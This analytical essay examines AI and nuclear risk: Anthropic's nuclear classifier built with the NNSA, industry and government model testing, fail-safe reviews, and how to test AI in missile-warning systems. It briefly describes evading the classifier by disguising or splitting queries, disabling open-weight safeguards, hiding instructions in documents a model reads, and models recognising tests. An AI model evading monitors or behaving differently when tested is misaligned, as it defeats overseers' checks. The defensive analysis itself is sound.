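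Anthropic found false positives after it deployed the classifier. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A further step, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarization, reviews several flagged conversations together, and the added context showed that these were harmless.

The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were sending worrying prompts as part of routine testing and did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the red-teamers weren't writing for the classifier, though they weren't trying to evade it either. A serious proliferator would disguise the purpose of a question or spread a project over many innocent-looking conversations. Anthropic reported no test against someone who knew about the classifier and tried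 to evade it.

The announcement also left out the indicators and what the NNSA had learned about Claude's abilities. There are good reasons to keep both secret, but outsiders therefore can't tell how dangerous Claude would be without the safeguard, only how well the safeguard did in one test.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls the effort "security theater". Khlaaf argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Khlaaf is right that a working classifier is no evidence that the model was dangerous. However, the argument holds only if a model needs secrets to help someone seeking a weapon. Even if Claude knew nothing of value, the classifier could also alert the company to a user who seems to be seeking such help.

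### How much a model could help

Allison and Herzog (2025) argue the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, published in *Risk Analysis*. They argue that a model could help without any secrets by replacing tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that specialists acquire by doing the work and rarely write down. A model trained on open scientific literature and technical manuals might guide less experienced staff through problems that used to require an expert. This could happen without any company intending it, because the market rewards models that are good at all of mathematics, coding and science, and some of that ability is also useful for weapons.

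Sceptics reply that states seeking the bomb have often gained less from new technology than they hoped. Montgomery, whom Allison and Herzog cite, suggests that states may struggle to fit emerging technologies into their nuclear programmes. Complexity, missing tacit knowledge and weak institutions slowed earlier attempts. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI is different because it is so widespread that a state probably already has people who can use it. They compare this to Ukraine, where hobbyists who raced drones became the core of the army's drone operations. The comparison is not very convincing, because the drone racers already had the skill the army needed, whereas someone who is good at using a chatbot has no experience of building a weapon and may not notice when its advice is wrong.

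To organise the argument, Allison and Herzog set up a simple model of a race between hiding and finding. Their Relative Advantage Index at time *t* is

RAI(*t*) = P(*t*) − D(*t*)

where P is a proliferator's ability to evade detection and D is the international community's ability to detect. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30 and detection is well ahead. P then follows a logistic curve, which rises quickly and flattens as the technology matures. D rises in steps, because governments and inspectors tend to improve their methods after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If P doubled before the next step in D, the index would be −10. If P then grew by another quarter, the lead would be gone.

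The starting values reflect a general view among experts that detection is ahead, and nobody measured them. Allison and Herzog say the index is a way to structure the discussion, not a forecast. It is useful for showing that inspectors can lose a large lead just by being slow. But the growth of P is an assumption of the model, so we can't use the index to estimate how much language models add. The NNSA's red-teamers may have better evidence about that than anyone who has published on the subject.

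The disagreement depends largely on what is holding proliferators back. A small group is probably held back by a lack of nuclear material rather than a lack of knowledge. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025), a report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, notes that experts generally regard access to nuclear material as the main bottleneck. Such a group probably could not build a modern weapon, and public information might already be enough for a crude one. If so, a chatbot with more nuclear knowledge would add little unless it also helped the group obtain material.

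A state can make its own material, but this usually takes large plants or produces emissions that others can detect. Inspectors have concentrated on this stage for decades because the final assembly of a weapon is much harder to see. So AI would probably matter most to a state if it made material easier to produce or the production harder to detect. Austin Long doubts AI's ability to design weapons because design requires data from past tests, but that objection doesn't apply to producing material. Allison and Herzog think AI could help with production, especially in combination with new manufacturing methods, but they don't claim that a state has used it this way.

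### The industry turns to stolen material

Anthropic promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for companies that build frontier models, and said other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop shared threat descriptions, evaluations and countermeasures, drawing on member companies and outside nuclear experts. The Forum releases material only after experts have reviewed it, because a paper on how AI might help an attacker could be useful to attackers.

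In the second half of 2025, the Forum and the Vienna Center ran a series of meetings between AI developers and nuclear security experts, which the Forum funded. The meetings dealt with secrecy by excluding weapon design, whereas the NNSA took a model to people with clearances. Participants considered whether AI could help someone steal nuclear material or sabotage a civilian nuclear facility. Much of this can be discussed without classified information.

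The experts thought AI would help an attacker mostly with choosing a target and planning, by drawing conclusions from more public information than a person could read. They expected it to help less with the attack itself, because an attacker would probably still need to physically enter the best-protected sites. Some doubted that the newest models add much even to the planning, since older software can also sift large amounts of data. The Frontier Model Forum's research update *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 2026) concludes that AI may speed up existing threats more than it creates new ones.

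The update also gives a reason the NNSA's method may not work well here. Specialist knowledge that is harmful by itself is easier to identify in chemistry or biology. An attack on a nuclear facility involves the same kinds of knowledge as an attack on other critical infrastructure, so a list of specifically nuclear warning signs would miss much of it or flag many innocent engineers. The Forum suggests it may make more sense to focus on testing the facilities' defences than on testing the models.

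Case Lackner and Kara go further and conclude that responsibility for dealing with the risk will fall disproportionately on the nuclear security community. The AI companies' association paid for the workshops, and this conclusion suits its members, but the argument for it is fairly strong. Facilities differ too much, and too much about them is secret, for a developer to anticipate every misuse. Anyone can also download an open-weight model, one whose developer has released its trained parameters, disable its safeguards, and run it on their own computer, where a classifier on Anthropic's servers has no effect.

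The Forum and the Vienna Center have described the problem more than they have tested it. The Forum lists shared evaluations that avoid classified information as possible future work. Case Lackner and Kara recommend regular, informal and non-attributable meetings, because few people know both fields. A wider discussion followed in April 2026, when more than 100 experts met at the Asilomar conference grounds in California to talk about AI and nuclear and biological weapons, according to *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026).

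### More companies under government testing

The US government has extended its testing of models to more companies. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the federal AI Safety Institute test their models for national security risks before release. The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that the center had renegotiated its earlier partnerships, that the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and that experts from across government can take part.

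Developers often give the center models with reduced safeguards or none. Testing these models measures what a user could get if the safeguards failed, while Anthropic's published figures measure how often its classifier catches a worrying request. A government needs both measurements to judge the risk. But NIST's announcement doesn't mention nuclear weapons, so it is not evidence that Google DeepMind's, Microsoft's or xAI's models have gone through anything like the NNSA's year of red-teaming.

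CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that closer ties between companies and the government's nuclear experts spread sensitive data across more organisations, some with weaker security than others, and give foreign hackers more to steal. The indicator list exposes fairly little by comparison, which is another point in its favour.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

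In early 2026 a dispute over the military's use of Claude put the NNSA partnership at risk. The Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

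A defence official told reporters that, during the talks, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an intercontinental missile headed for the United States. The official said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and work it out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. There is no public record of the meeting to show which account is correct.

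Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the main dates from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new terms, and on 26 February Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

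The president's order covered the NNSA's work with Anthropic, even though the NNSA is part of the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, and the work did not involve autonomous weapons or surveillance. An NNSA spokesperson said the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", according to Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Claude was also available throughout Lawrence Livermore, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). The outcome of the department's review does not seem to be public.

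The courts have since divided. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026) wrote in November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably grant it.

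When the pilot became public in late 2024, Axios questioned whether such safety testing would survive the change of president. It did, and the classifier came out under the new administration. The threat to this testing came a year later, from a dispute over how a different department could use the same company's product. Government testing continued even then, and NIST's center signed its three new agreements about two months after Hegseth's determination. Politics seems to have affected which companies the government works with more than whether it tests models.

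That is still a serious weakness. Anthropic can presumably keep running the classifier on its own systems whatever the government decides. But without the NNSA it can't check a new version against classified knowledge, and the indicators would slowly go out of date as models and their users change. A sensible precaution would be to put safety testing in a separate agreement, so that it continues if a purchase falls through. This would have helped only to a limited extent in February, because the president's order covered all use of the company's technology.

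### What would carry over to nuclear command

All of this work concerns people who want a nuclear weapon or the material for one. A model that refused all their requests could still mislead an officer trying to work out whether a missile is on its way. The Forum's research update expressly excludes weaknesses in AI that nuclear facilities use, such as AI in command, control and communications.

The secure test setting would be the easiest part to reuse for testing how models handle warning data. If the NNSA can question a commercial model in a top-secret environment, officers from Strategic Command can do the same, using real procedures and realistic warning data that the developer never sees. They would look for different faults, such as a summary that omits a radar operator's doubts, or a model that treats two reports from one satellite as independent confirmation.

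They could then list those faults for the developer, as the NNSA did with its indicators. An entry such as "Check whether the model counts the same source twice" would tell the developer what to fix without revealing anything about a particular sensor. But the list would need more care than the NNSA's, because someone who stole a detailed list of a warning model's faults would learn how to deceive it, while the NNSA's indicators would show a thief how to avoid attention. A general list would be safer to share but less useful to engineers, and only the officers who know the system could judge how much detail to include.

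Artificial test cases would work for some functions but not others. The NNSA could label each prompt as worrying or harmless. A tester can label invented sensor data in the same way, because whoever designed the data knows whether it contains an attack. Nobody can label a recommendation to a president as clearly, because experts who agree on every fact of a crisis may still disagree about whether raising the alert level was a mistake. When they disagree, a detection rate has no clear meaning.

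Learning from daily use is the part of this approach that is hardest to apply to nuclear warning. Anthropic discovered the classifier's false positives by running it on real conversations, and they appeared when an international crisis changed what people were discussing. CNA's researchers had warned in 2023 that a crisis could cause similar errors in military models trained mostly on peacetime data. The consequences for Claude were minor because there was time for a second review to correct the errors. A warning centre has no real attacks to learn from, and during an actual alert it may have only minutes for a second review.

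Anthropic and the NNSA both wanted Claude to be useless to someone building a bomb, and rival governments might well want the same of their own companies' models. But in nuclear command the government is the customer, and it may not want a supplier to know where its software fails or to have a say in how it is used. The argument over the missile scenario was about the supplier's say in use, and it began before anyone had publicly proposed putting Claude into a warning system.

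## National fail-safe reviews and the testing of rare failures

If a government adds AI to a missile-warning system, only people with access to that system can test the two together. The United States has twice given an independent group this kind of access, in what it calls a fail-safe review. Both groups looked for ways someone might use a nuclear weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority, and the second group also considered AI.

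### The review of 1990 to 1992

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025) traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear operations to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. The Air Force wanted to be able to launch its alert bombers and be sure that they would turn back unless they received a specific order to continue to their targets.

In February 1990 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, proposed a "fail-safe review" of the safeguards on American nuclear weapons. He took the name from a 1962 novel about a bomber that can't be called back. He thought the danger of deliberate war had fallen as the Soviet bloc changed, but the danger of an accidental or unauthorised launch had not. He wanted the review done by experts who weren't currently responsible for the weapons' safety. He also wanted President Bush to challenge the Soviet Union to carry out a similar review, according to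 the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Asks U.S.-Soviet ‘Fail-Safe Review’ to Avert an Unwarranted Missile Launch* (1990).

The military had resisted some obvious improvements. The Navy was the only service without electronic locks on its nuclear weapons, and it argued that locks were unnecessary and would weaken deterrence. The Navy and the Air Force also opposed devices that could destroy a missile after launch, because an enemy who learned to trigger them could stop an American strike.

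Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, set up a committee under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador. Five study groups worked on policy, weapon systems, command and control, remote destruction, and control devices. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) says the committee heard from authorities outside government, used red-teaming and considered dissenting views. The committee's main question was whether the command system could both prevent unauthorised use and reliably carry out an authorised order, the two requirements of the always/never rule.

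Andreasen (2024) recounts in *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* that the committee called for more than 50 steps. Most of them are still secret. Later Pentagon documents mention plans for coded locks on ballistic missile submarines, and the Navy seems to have finished adding them in 1996 or 1997. Very little public information exists about what happened to the idea of destroying missiles in flight. The redacted report also suggests measures with Russia, including a shared lexicon of command-and-control terms, but its paragraph on China is entirely classified.

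### The review of 2022 to 2024

Nunn later co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which in 2020 began to press for a second review. In the defence act for 2022, Congress told the Pentagon to arrange one modelled on the first. The Pentagon defined its scope as nuclear weapons, NC3, and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. The reviewers finished in 2024, and Congress received a briefing, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*.

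Almost nothing else about the outcome is public. The best source is the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Asia-Pacific Leadership Network–Pakistan Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026), a summary of an online meeting of American and Pakistani officials and experts in May 2026. It confirms that the reviewers examined threats from AI, but gives no findings. Participants suggested that the United States could repeat only the AI part of the review, because the technology has changed so much since 2024.

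The Biden administration chose not to release even a redacted version of the review. It reasoned that if it did, other countries would be expected to publish theirs, and so would be less likely to hold a review at all. The Trump administration had said nothing publicly about the review by October 2025, when Berghofer was writing. That month, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still planning to encourage the government to carry out the recommendations. Outsiders therefore don't know what the reviewers found about AI or whether anyone has acted on it.

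### What other nuclear states do

No other nuclear-armed state is known to have held a comprehensive review of this kind. Britain and France argue that they don't need one, because they check their weapons continuously.

In Britain, a Ministry of Defence group reports every year on the vulnerability of the whole deterrent. The United States also reviews the British arrangements annually under a 1958 agreement. British officials told the organisers of a London meeting in October 2024 that an American-style independent review could in theory "review the reviewers" but might be redundant, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–United Kingdom Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025). Their doubt is reasonable, since Britain has one nuclear weapon system and the United States has many. But both countries use the Trident missile, so their experts may well miss some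 of the same weaknesses.

France separates the people who carry out the nuclear mission from those who check its security. A special gendarmerie unit does some of the checking and doesn't answer to the military chief of staff. Staff also report irregularities too minor to count as incidents, so the organisation can correct them before several combine. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *European Leadership Network–France Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2025) records that officials at a Paris meeting said they saw no immediate need for an outside review. France has also adapted its rules to new threats, with a 2024 decree responding to the growing vulnerability of critical information technology.

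American law, under *Chapter 24* of the U.S. Code, also requires officials to assess the delivery systems and the command system in every even-numbered year. These assessments are internal, though, and an outside group may notice assumptions that the people who run a system every day no longer question.

The Chinese case is less clear. American and Chinese experts discussed fail-safe reviews in Beijing in 2024 and 2025, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2025 China-U.S. Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue* (2026) sets out the organisers' agreed plan to keep promoting a Chinese review. In *Nuclear Fail-Safe*, Zhu (2024), from the Beijing think tank that hosted the second meeting, says that China would welcome hearing about the American experience. Zhu also argues that China's no-first-use policy and its reported practice of storing warheads apart from missiles give its leaders more time. That would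 make a false alarm less dangerous, as long as the practice continues in a crisis.

Pakistan has internal scrutiny, but its experts and officials acknowledged at the 2026 dialogue that only a few people there see the risks across the whole system from day to day. This is probably true of most nuclear states. The Nuclear Threat Initiative has also held a workshop with Indian officials, but its list of workshops doesn't include Russia, Israel or North Korea.

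### Three assumptions that AI weakens

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative argued that AI may invalidate three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that people can adequately test the technology. The organisation has a stake in the argument because it has campaigned for reviews for years, but each assumption is worth examining.

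Engineers can check a coded lock against its specification. A warning model trained on thousands of recorded launches has a specification for its purpose, but no engineer wrote the rule it uses to tell a missile from a meteor. It can therefore meet every written requirement and still rely on an accidental feature of the records, such as the season when most of the test launches took place. Older systems did not always behave as designed either, as the false alarms of the Cold War show, but investigators can usually trace a fault in ordinary code to the line that caused it.

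The failure of the second assumption is harder to notice, because AI can shape what a president believes without changing who has the authority to launch. A reviewer who checks only who may give the order would miss this influence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative asks what human control means if leaders depend on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that they need AI to keep up.

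The third assumption seems the most vulnerable. A lock accepts a limited set of codes, but a warning model must handle every combination of weather, debris, sensor faults and enemy deception. Testers cannot try them all, and commercial developers may change a model faster than officials can test it. Testing can still reveal a great deal if the tester knows what a good result proves.

### Testing one component

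In this hypothetical example, a reviewer has to judge software that reads infrared satellite data and flags possible missile launches for an officer. Most of the tests follow the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a risk assessment framework. Under that proposal, five defence and nuclear bodies would write common guidance, and the Pentagon's AI office and Strategic Command would apply it. The AI office and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves nuclear requirements.

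The reviewer starts by defining the software's function, since "supports early warning" is too vague to test. A better definition requires the software to mark a suspicious heat source within 20 seconds, show the original signal beside the mark, and never remove a signal from the screen. The definition also determines how strict the tests should be. The Federation of American Scientists sees less operational risk in software that models how warheads age than in software for warning or decision support, although the modelling software could still leak weapon data if badly secured.

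The reviewer next needs recordings from the actual satellites, because performance on public test sets is a poor guide to how the tool will handle data from secret sensors in real conditions. These recordings need to include difficult cases, such as a sensor that has drifted out of alignment, a minute of missing data, or sunlight on high cloud. A red team then supplies hostile data, such as decoys built to look like a launch or altered training records that teach the software to ignore a real one. If the tool includes a language model, the team can also hide instructions in the documents the model reads.

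The federation's memo proposes testing against "a range of known attacks", which leaves out attacks that nobody has thought of yet. AI is also making attackers more capable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, though the network had no active defenders. A list of known attacks from the year before would be a poor guide to the attacks a nuclear network faces.

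The reviewer then has officers use the software. The Federation of American Scientists wants the conditions to be as close as possible to real use, with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. An officer near the end of a night shift might receive 20 marks, two of them wrong, while a senior commander is on the phone asking for an answer. The reviewer would record what the officer believed and what they passed on. Some shifts should work without the software for comparison.

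All of this has to happen again after an update. A new version may do better on average and still fail on a case that the old one handled, and officers who learned the old version's weaknesses may trust the new one where they shouldn't. A full national review takes years, so participants in the Pakistan dialogue proposed smaller reviews of a single technology or process in between. These could start with one component, but would have to examine how it interacts with the rest of the system.

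The rules for warheads already provide a model for this. The U.S. Code requires the heads of the weapons laboratories to assess the warheads every year, and a team that includes experts from the other two laboratories must then challenge each head's conclusions. For AI, one laboratory or military unit could test the software and a competing one could try to prove the results wrong.

### What 300 clean runs prove

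The federation's memo does not specify how often the software would have to succeed before anyone could trust it. Three illustrations, all using invented numbers, show why this is hard to determine.

In the first, a tester runs the software on *n* independent cases and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure in each case is *p*, then the chance of a completely clean record is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

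Setting this probability equal to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*. So after 300 clean runs, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, a tester would still see 300 clean runs about once in 20 attempts. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, and below one in a million takes about three million. By the same arithmetic, a clean result on about 80 harmless prompts could not rule out a false positive rate of nearly 4 per cent in the NNSA's classifier.

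A computer can run three million simulated launches, but the failure rate estimated from them is reliable only if the cases are independent and resemble the ones the software will encounter. A thousand versions of one recorded launch, each with slightly different noise, may add little information to the original. More runs also make the estimate more precise without making the simulation more realistic. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that there are no real data from nuclear conflict to train on, and testers lack those data too.

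Testing people is even slower. If each drill takes ten minutes, 300 drills take 50 hours, and the officers know throughout that no missiles are coming. Frontier models also often recognise tests, as the UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), so a clean record may only show how a model behaves when it suspects a test. This is a problem for language models that summarise or advise, but much less so for a narrow program that only sorts infrared signals.

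### When the alarm sounds

The second illustration concerns the meaning of an alarm. Suppose that the satellites see 10,000 harmless heat sources a year, and that the software mistakes each one for an attack with a chance of 1 in 10,000. That makes one false alarm a year on average. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year and that the software would detect 99 per cent of attacks. The expected number of true alarms a year is then 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099. The share of alarms that are real is

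0.00099 / (0.00099 + 1) ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000. This software would have an error rate that most engineers would envy, and 999 of its 1,000 alarms would still be false.

| Change to the example | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The software detects every attack | Still about 1 in 1,000 |
| It mistakes only 1 harmless event in 100,000 | About 1 in 100 |
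| A second, independent check confirms 99% of real attacks and 1 false alarm in 1,000 | About 1 in 2 |
| The second check often makes the same mistakes and confirms 1 false alarm in 10 | About 1 in 100 |

Better detection hardly changes the result, because false alarms vastly outnumber real ones. The second check makes the biggest difference, but most of the benefit disappears if both checks make the same mistakes.

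The chance of an attack is also higher in a crisis. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of an attack during one tense month, more than a third of that month's alarms would be real. An officer should therefore read the same mark on the screen differently in that month than in a quiet year, and a fixed label such as "99 per cent accurate" would mislead in both. The software can't supply the true chance of an attack, because nobody knows it. A confident false alarm is also most dangerous in a crisis, when people have good reason to take alarms seriously.

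### Two checks and one cause

The third illustration concerns two safeguards that back each other up, each of which fails once in 1,000 cases. If their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million cases (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). If a tenth of each safeguard's failures instead come from a cause that disables both, that cause alone makes them fail together once in 10,000 cases (1/10 × 1/1,000). Joint failure is then about a hundred times more likely, although each safeguard is as reliable as before.

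In a warning system, the shared cause could be one model that processes both satellite and radar data, or two models from different suppliers trained on the same records. It could also be an officer who trusts both. In this example, cutting the proportion of failures that are shared from a tenth to a hundredth would help about as much as making both checks ten times more reliable, and may well be cheaper.

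In August 2007, in a case that did not involve AI, an American B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles that the crew believed carried inert warheads. The loaded plane had stood for about nine hours without a special guard. Several people should have noticed the mistake through checks that were independent on paper. Zhu cites the investigators' finding of a general "breakdown in training, discipline, supervision, and leadership", which weakened all of those checks.

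### A number for acceptable risk

An article in the defence magazine War on the Rocks goes further and proposes that states agree on a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch, on the model of civil nuclear regulation. It rightly argues that a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't show how safe the whole system is. Under a numerical limit, officials would also have to state how much an AI tool adds to the risk instead of asserting that it is safe.

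But nobody could test directly whether a system met the limit. If the limit were one accidental launch in a million years, officials would have to estimate the failure rates of the parts and combine them. As the third illustration shows, wrongly assuming that the parts fail independently could make the estimate a hundred times too low. The estimate would be more useful for comparing two designs under the same assumptions than for proving that either is safe. A rival would have no reason to believe it without seeing the calculation.

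Reviewers can avoid part of this problem by asking what happens when a component fails, as well as how often it fails. The Air Force's bombers of 1958 were meant to turn back unless they received an order to continue, so nobody had to prove that the radios would never fail. An AI tool can work in a similar way if it only adds marks to a screen that still shows every original signal, and if officers can switch it off and carry on as before. Officers would need to practice working without the tool regularly, because after years of using it they may no longer be able to.

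This approach has limits for early warning. A bomber that turns back by mistake may leave a target unstruck, but it does not start a war. Warning software has no equally safe default, because it can report a false attack or miss a real one. The best default is probably more time to decide, which depends on policy and on how well the forces would survive an attack.

The French habit of reporting minor irregularities would help with the shortage of data. A warning centre may go decades without a major failure, but its staff could see hundreds of small ones in a year, such as a mark that an officer overruled, two sensors that disagreed, or a summary that left out a doubt. Reports of these can show whether supposedly separate safeguards tend to fail together, though they can't be used to measure the rate of catastrophic failure.

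### Access without outside proof

A national review gives better access than any workshop or simulation, because the reviewers can read the actual procedures, talk to the crews and test software on real sensor data. The American and Pakistani participants in the 2026 dialogue endorsed choosing reviewers who do not currently hold operational jobs in the nuclear force, and assuring people who disclose a weakness that it will stay secret and that nobody will punish them. That assurance matters especially for AI, since an officer who has stopped checking the software's output is unlikely to admit it to someone who decides on promotions.

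Secrecy helps reviewers find weaknesses, but it also makes their conclusions useless as proof to a rival. Jaffery (2026), in *Failsafe Reviews*, argues that a review could still build confidence, because a state can hold one without negotiations and show that it takes the danger seriously. Jaffery expects that a Chinese review would somewhat ease American worries about China's lack of transparency. The reassurance would be limited because a government could announce a review and then hold a superficial one, or none at all.

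A rival might find even a genuine review worrying, because the same work can make weapons more certain to launch when ordered. Jaffery gives that greater certainty as a reason for states to want reviews. A state's own account of a failure also doesn't always convince a suspicious neighbour. After an Indian missile landed in Pakistan in March 2022, India blamed a technical malfunction, but several senior Pakistani officials believed that India had been testing their defences, according to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Nuclear ‘Fail-Safe’ Reviews and Risk Reduction Approaches in South Asia*.

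### What a state could publish

The Biden administration's reason for secrecy makes sense if the aim is to persuade secretive governments to hold reviews. The participants in the Pakistan dialogue nevertheless called the continued classification a missed opportunity in some ways, and the 1992 report shows that there is a middle course. Some things would give a rival very little help:

| What to publish | Precedent or proposal | Help to an attacker |
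|---|---|---|
| Who led the review and what it covered | The redacted 1992 report | Very little |
| Definitions of terms | British officials saw merit in a glossary for the P5 | Almost none |
| Standing rules and who checks them | France's defence code | Little |
| How officials test AI, and when they retest it | The FAS proposal, which is not official | Little, if the test data stay secret |
| General types of failure found | None for AI | Some, depending on the detail |
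| Test results and specific weaknesses | None | Potentially a great deal |

Defining terms would be a sensible start, since "fail-safe" has no easy equivalent in Chinese, Russian or French. Berghofer suggests that the P5 could then explain in general terms how each state prevents new technologies from interfering with nuclear command. For AI, a state could say whether its reviewers tested people and software together, and whether an update triggers a new test, without revealing where the software is.

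Publication can also let outsiders check what happened afterward. Later Pentagon documents mentioned plans to add locks to the Navy's submarines, so researchers could establish that the Navy had probably added them. Software leaves fewer traces of this kind, so a government that wanted credit for retesting a warning model would have to announce it, and others would still have to take its word for it.

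Participants in the Pakistan dialogue hoped that states holding separate reviews would find similar weaknesses and start talking about them. The states can learn that their weaknesses are similar only if someone discloses at least the general types of failure, which is one reason to consider parallel reviews by rivals.

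## Earlier joint experiments between states on nuclear weapons

No two rivals are known to have held fail-safe reviews in parallel, but Americans and Soviets (later Russians) worked together on three narrower nuclear problems between 1988 and 2000. They measured each other's nuclear explosions, tried to detect a warhead on a warship, and watched for false missile warnings at the turn of the millennium. From 2007, Britain and Norway, which are allies, rehearsed how inspectors could check that a country had dismantled a warhead without learning how to build one.

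### Two explosions and a disputed limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests by the United States and the Soviet Union to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified it by the mid-1980s. Both said they were complying, but about 160 claims of cheating were on file in Geneva, according to *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996), a discussion among American participants published in Los Alamos Science. The two governments could not agree on how to measure the yield of each other's tests.

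The usual method was seismic. Monitoring stations abroad recorded the waves from an explosion, and analysts converted their magnitude *M* into a yield *q* with a formula of the form

*M* = *A* + *B* log *q* + bias correction

where *A* and *B* come from past explosions of known yield. The bias correction is necessary because, as van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain, hot rock deep under Nevada weakens seismic waves much more than the rock under the Soviet test sites does. A formula based on Nevada therefore makes a Soviet bomb look bigger than it is. In 1965 it had turned an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska into one of 300 kilotons. An American review panel accepted the need for a correction in 1977, but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Through most of the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

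The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic measurements with CORRTEX, which uses an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens indicates the yield. Using CORRTEX required Americans to be at the Soviet test site. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurements, and one American member remembers the delegations in Geneva getting almost nothing done for a year and a half.

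In September 1987 the American and Soviet foreign ministers proposed trying out the methods for measuring nuclear tests. Specialists visited each other's test sites the following January. In July they compared their measurements of how shocks travel through the rock and found that they agreed closely. Both teams measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S., Soviets Seem Near Accord on Verifying Limited A-Tests* describes the Soviet team's own cable system, which had switches that the shock wave destroyed one after another. The American participants recall that the two sides' cable data agreed well at both sites.

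According to the public figures, CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, which would have been an American violation, while Soviet seismic stations put it at 140. These figures are compatible, because the Americans claimed that CORRTEX was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, so a 140-kiloton explosion could produce a reading anywhere between about 108 and 182. But each government used the results to support the method it already preferred. On the day of the second test, a White House statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988) said the experiments had demonstrated CORRTEX's effectiveness. The Soviet news agency TASS noted with some irony that CORRTEX had registered an American "violation", while the Soviet seismic readings showed that the Americans had kept to the limit.

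They resolved this by accepting both methods. Under the protocol to the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), which came into force in December 1990, each side could use the cable method, the seismic method or both on any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. It could also carry out on-site inspections of tests above 35 kilotons, with some restrictions. American and Soviet engineers had meanwhile designed devices that stopped the sensing cables from picking up secret information about the weapon. Although Soviet officials had reportedly agreed to publication, the US government never released the yield data from the Soviet explosion, or from five earlier tests that the Soviet Union had told it about, so outside scientists couldn't check the result.

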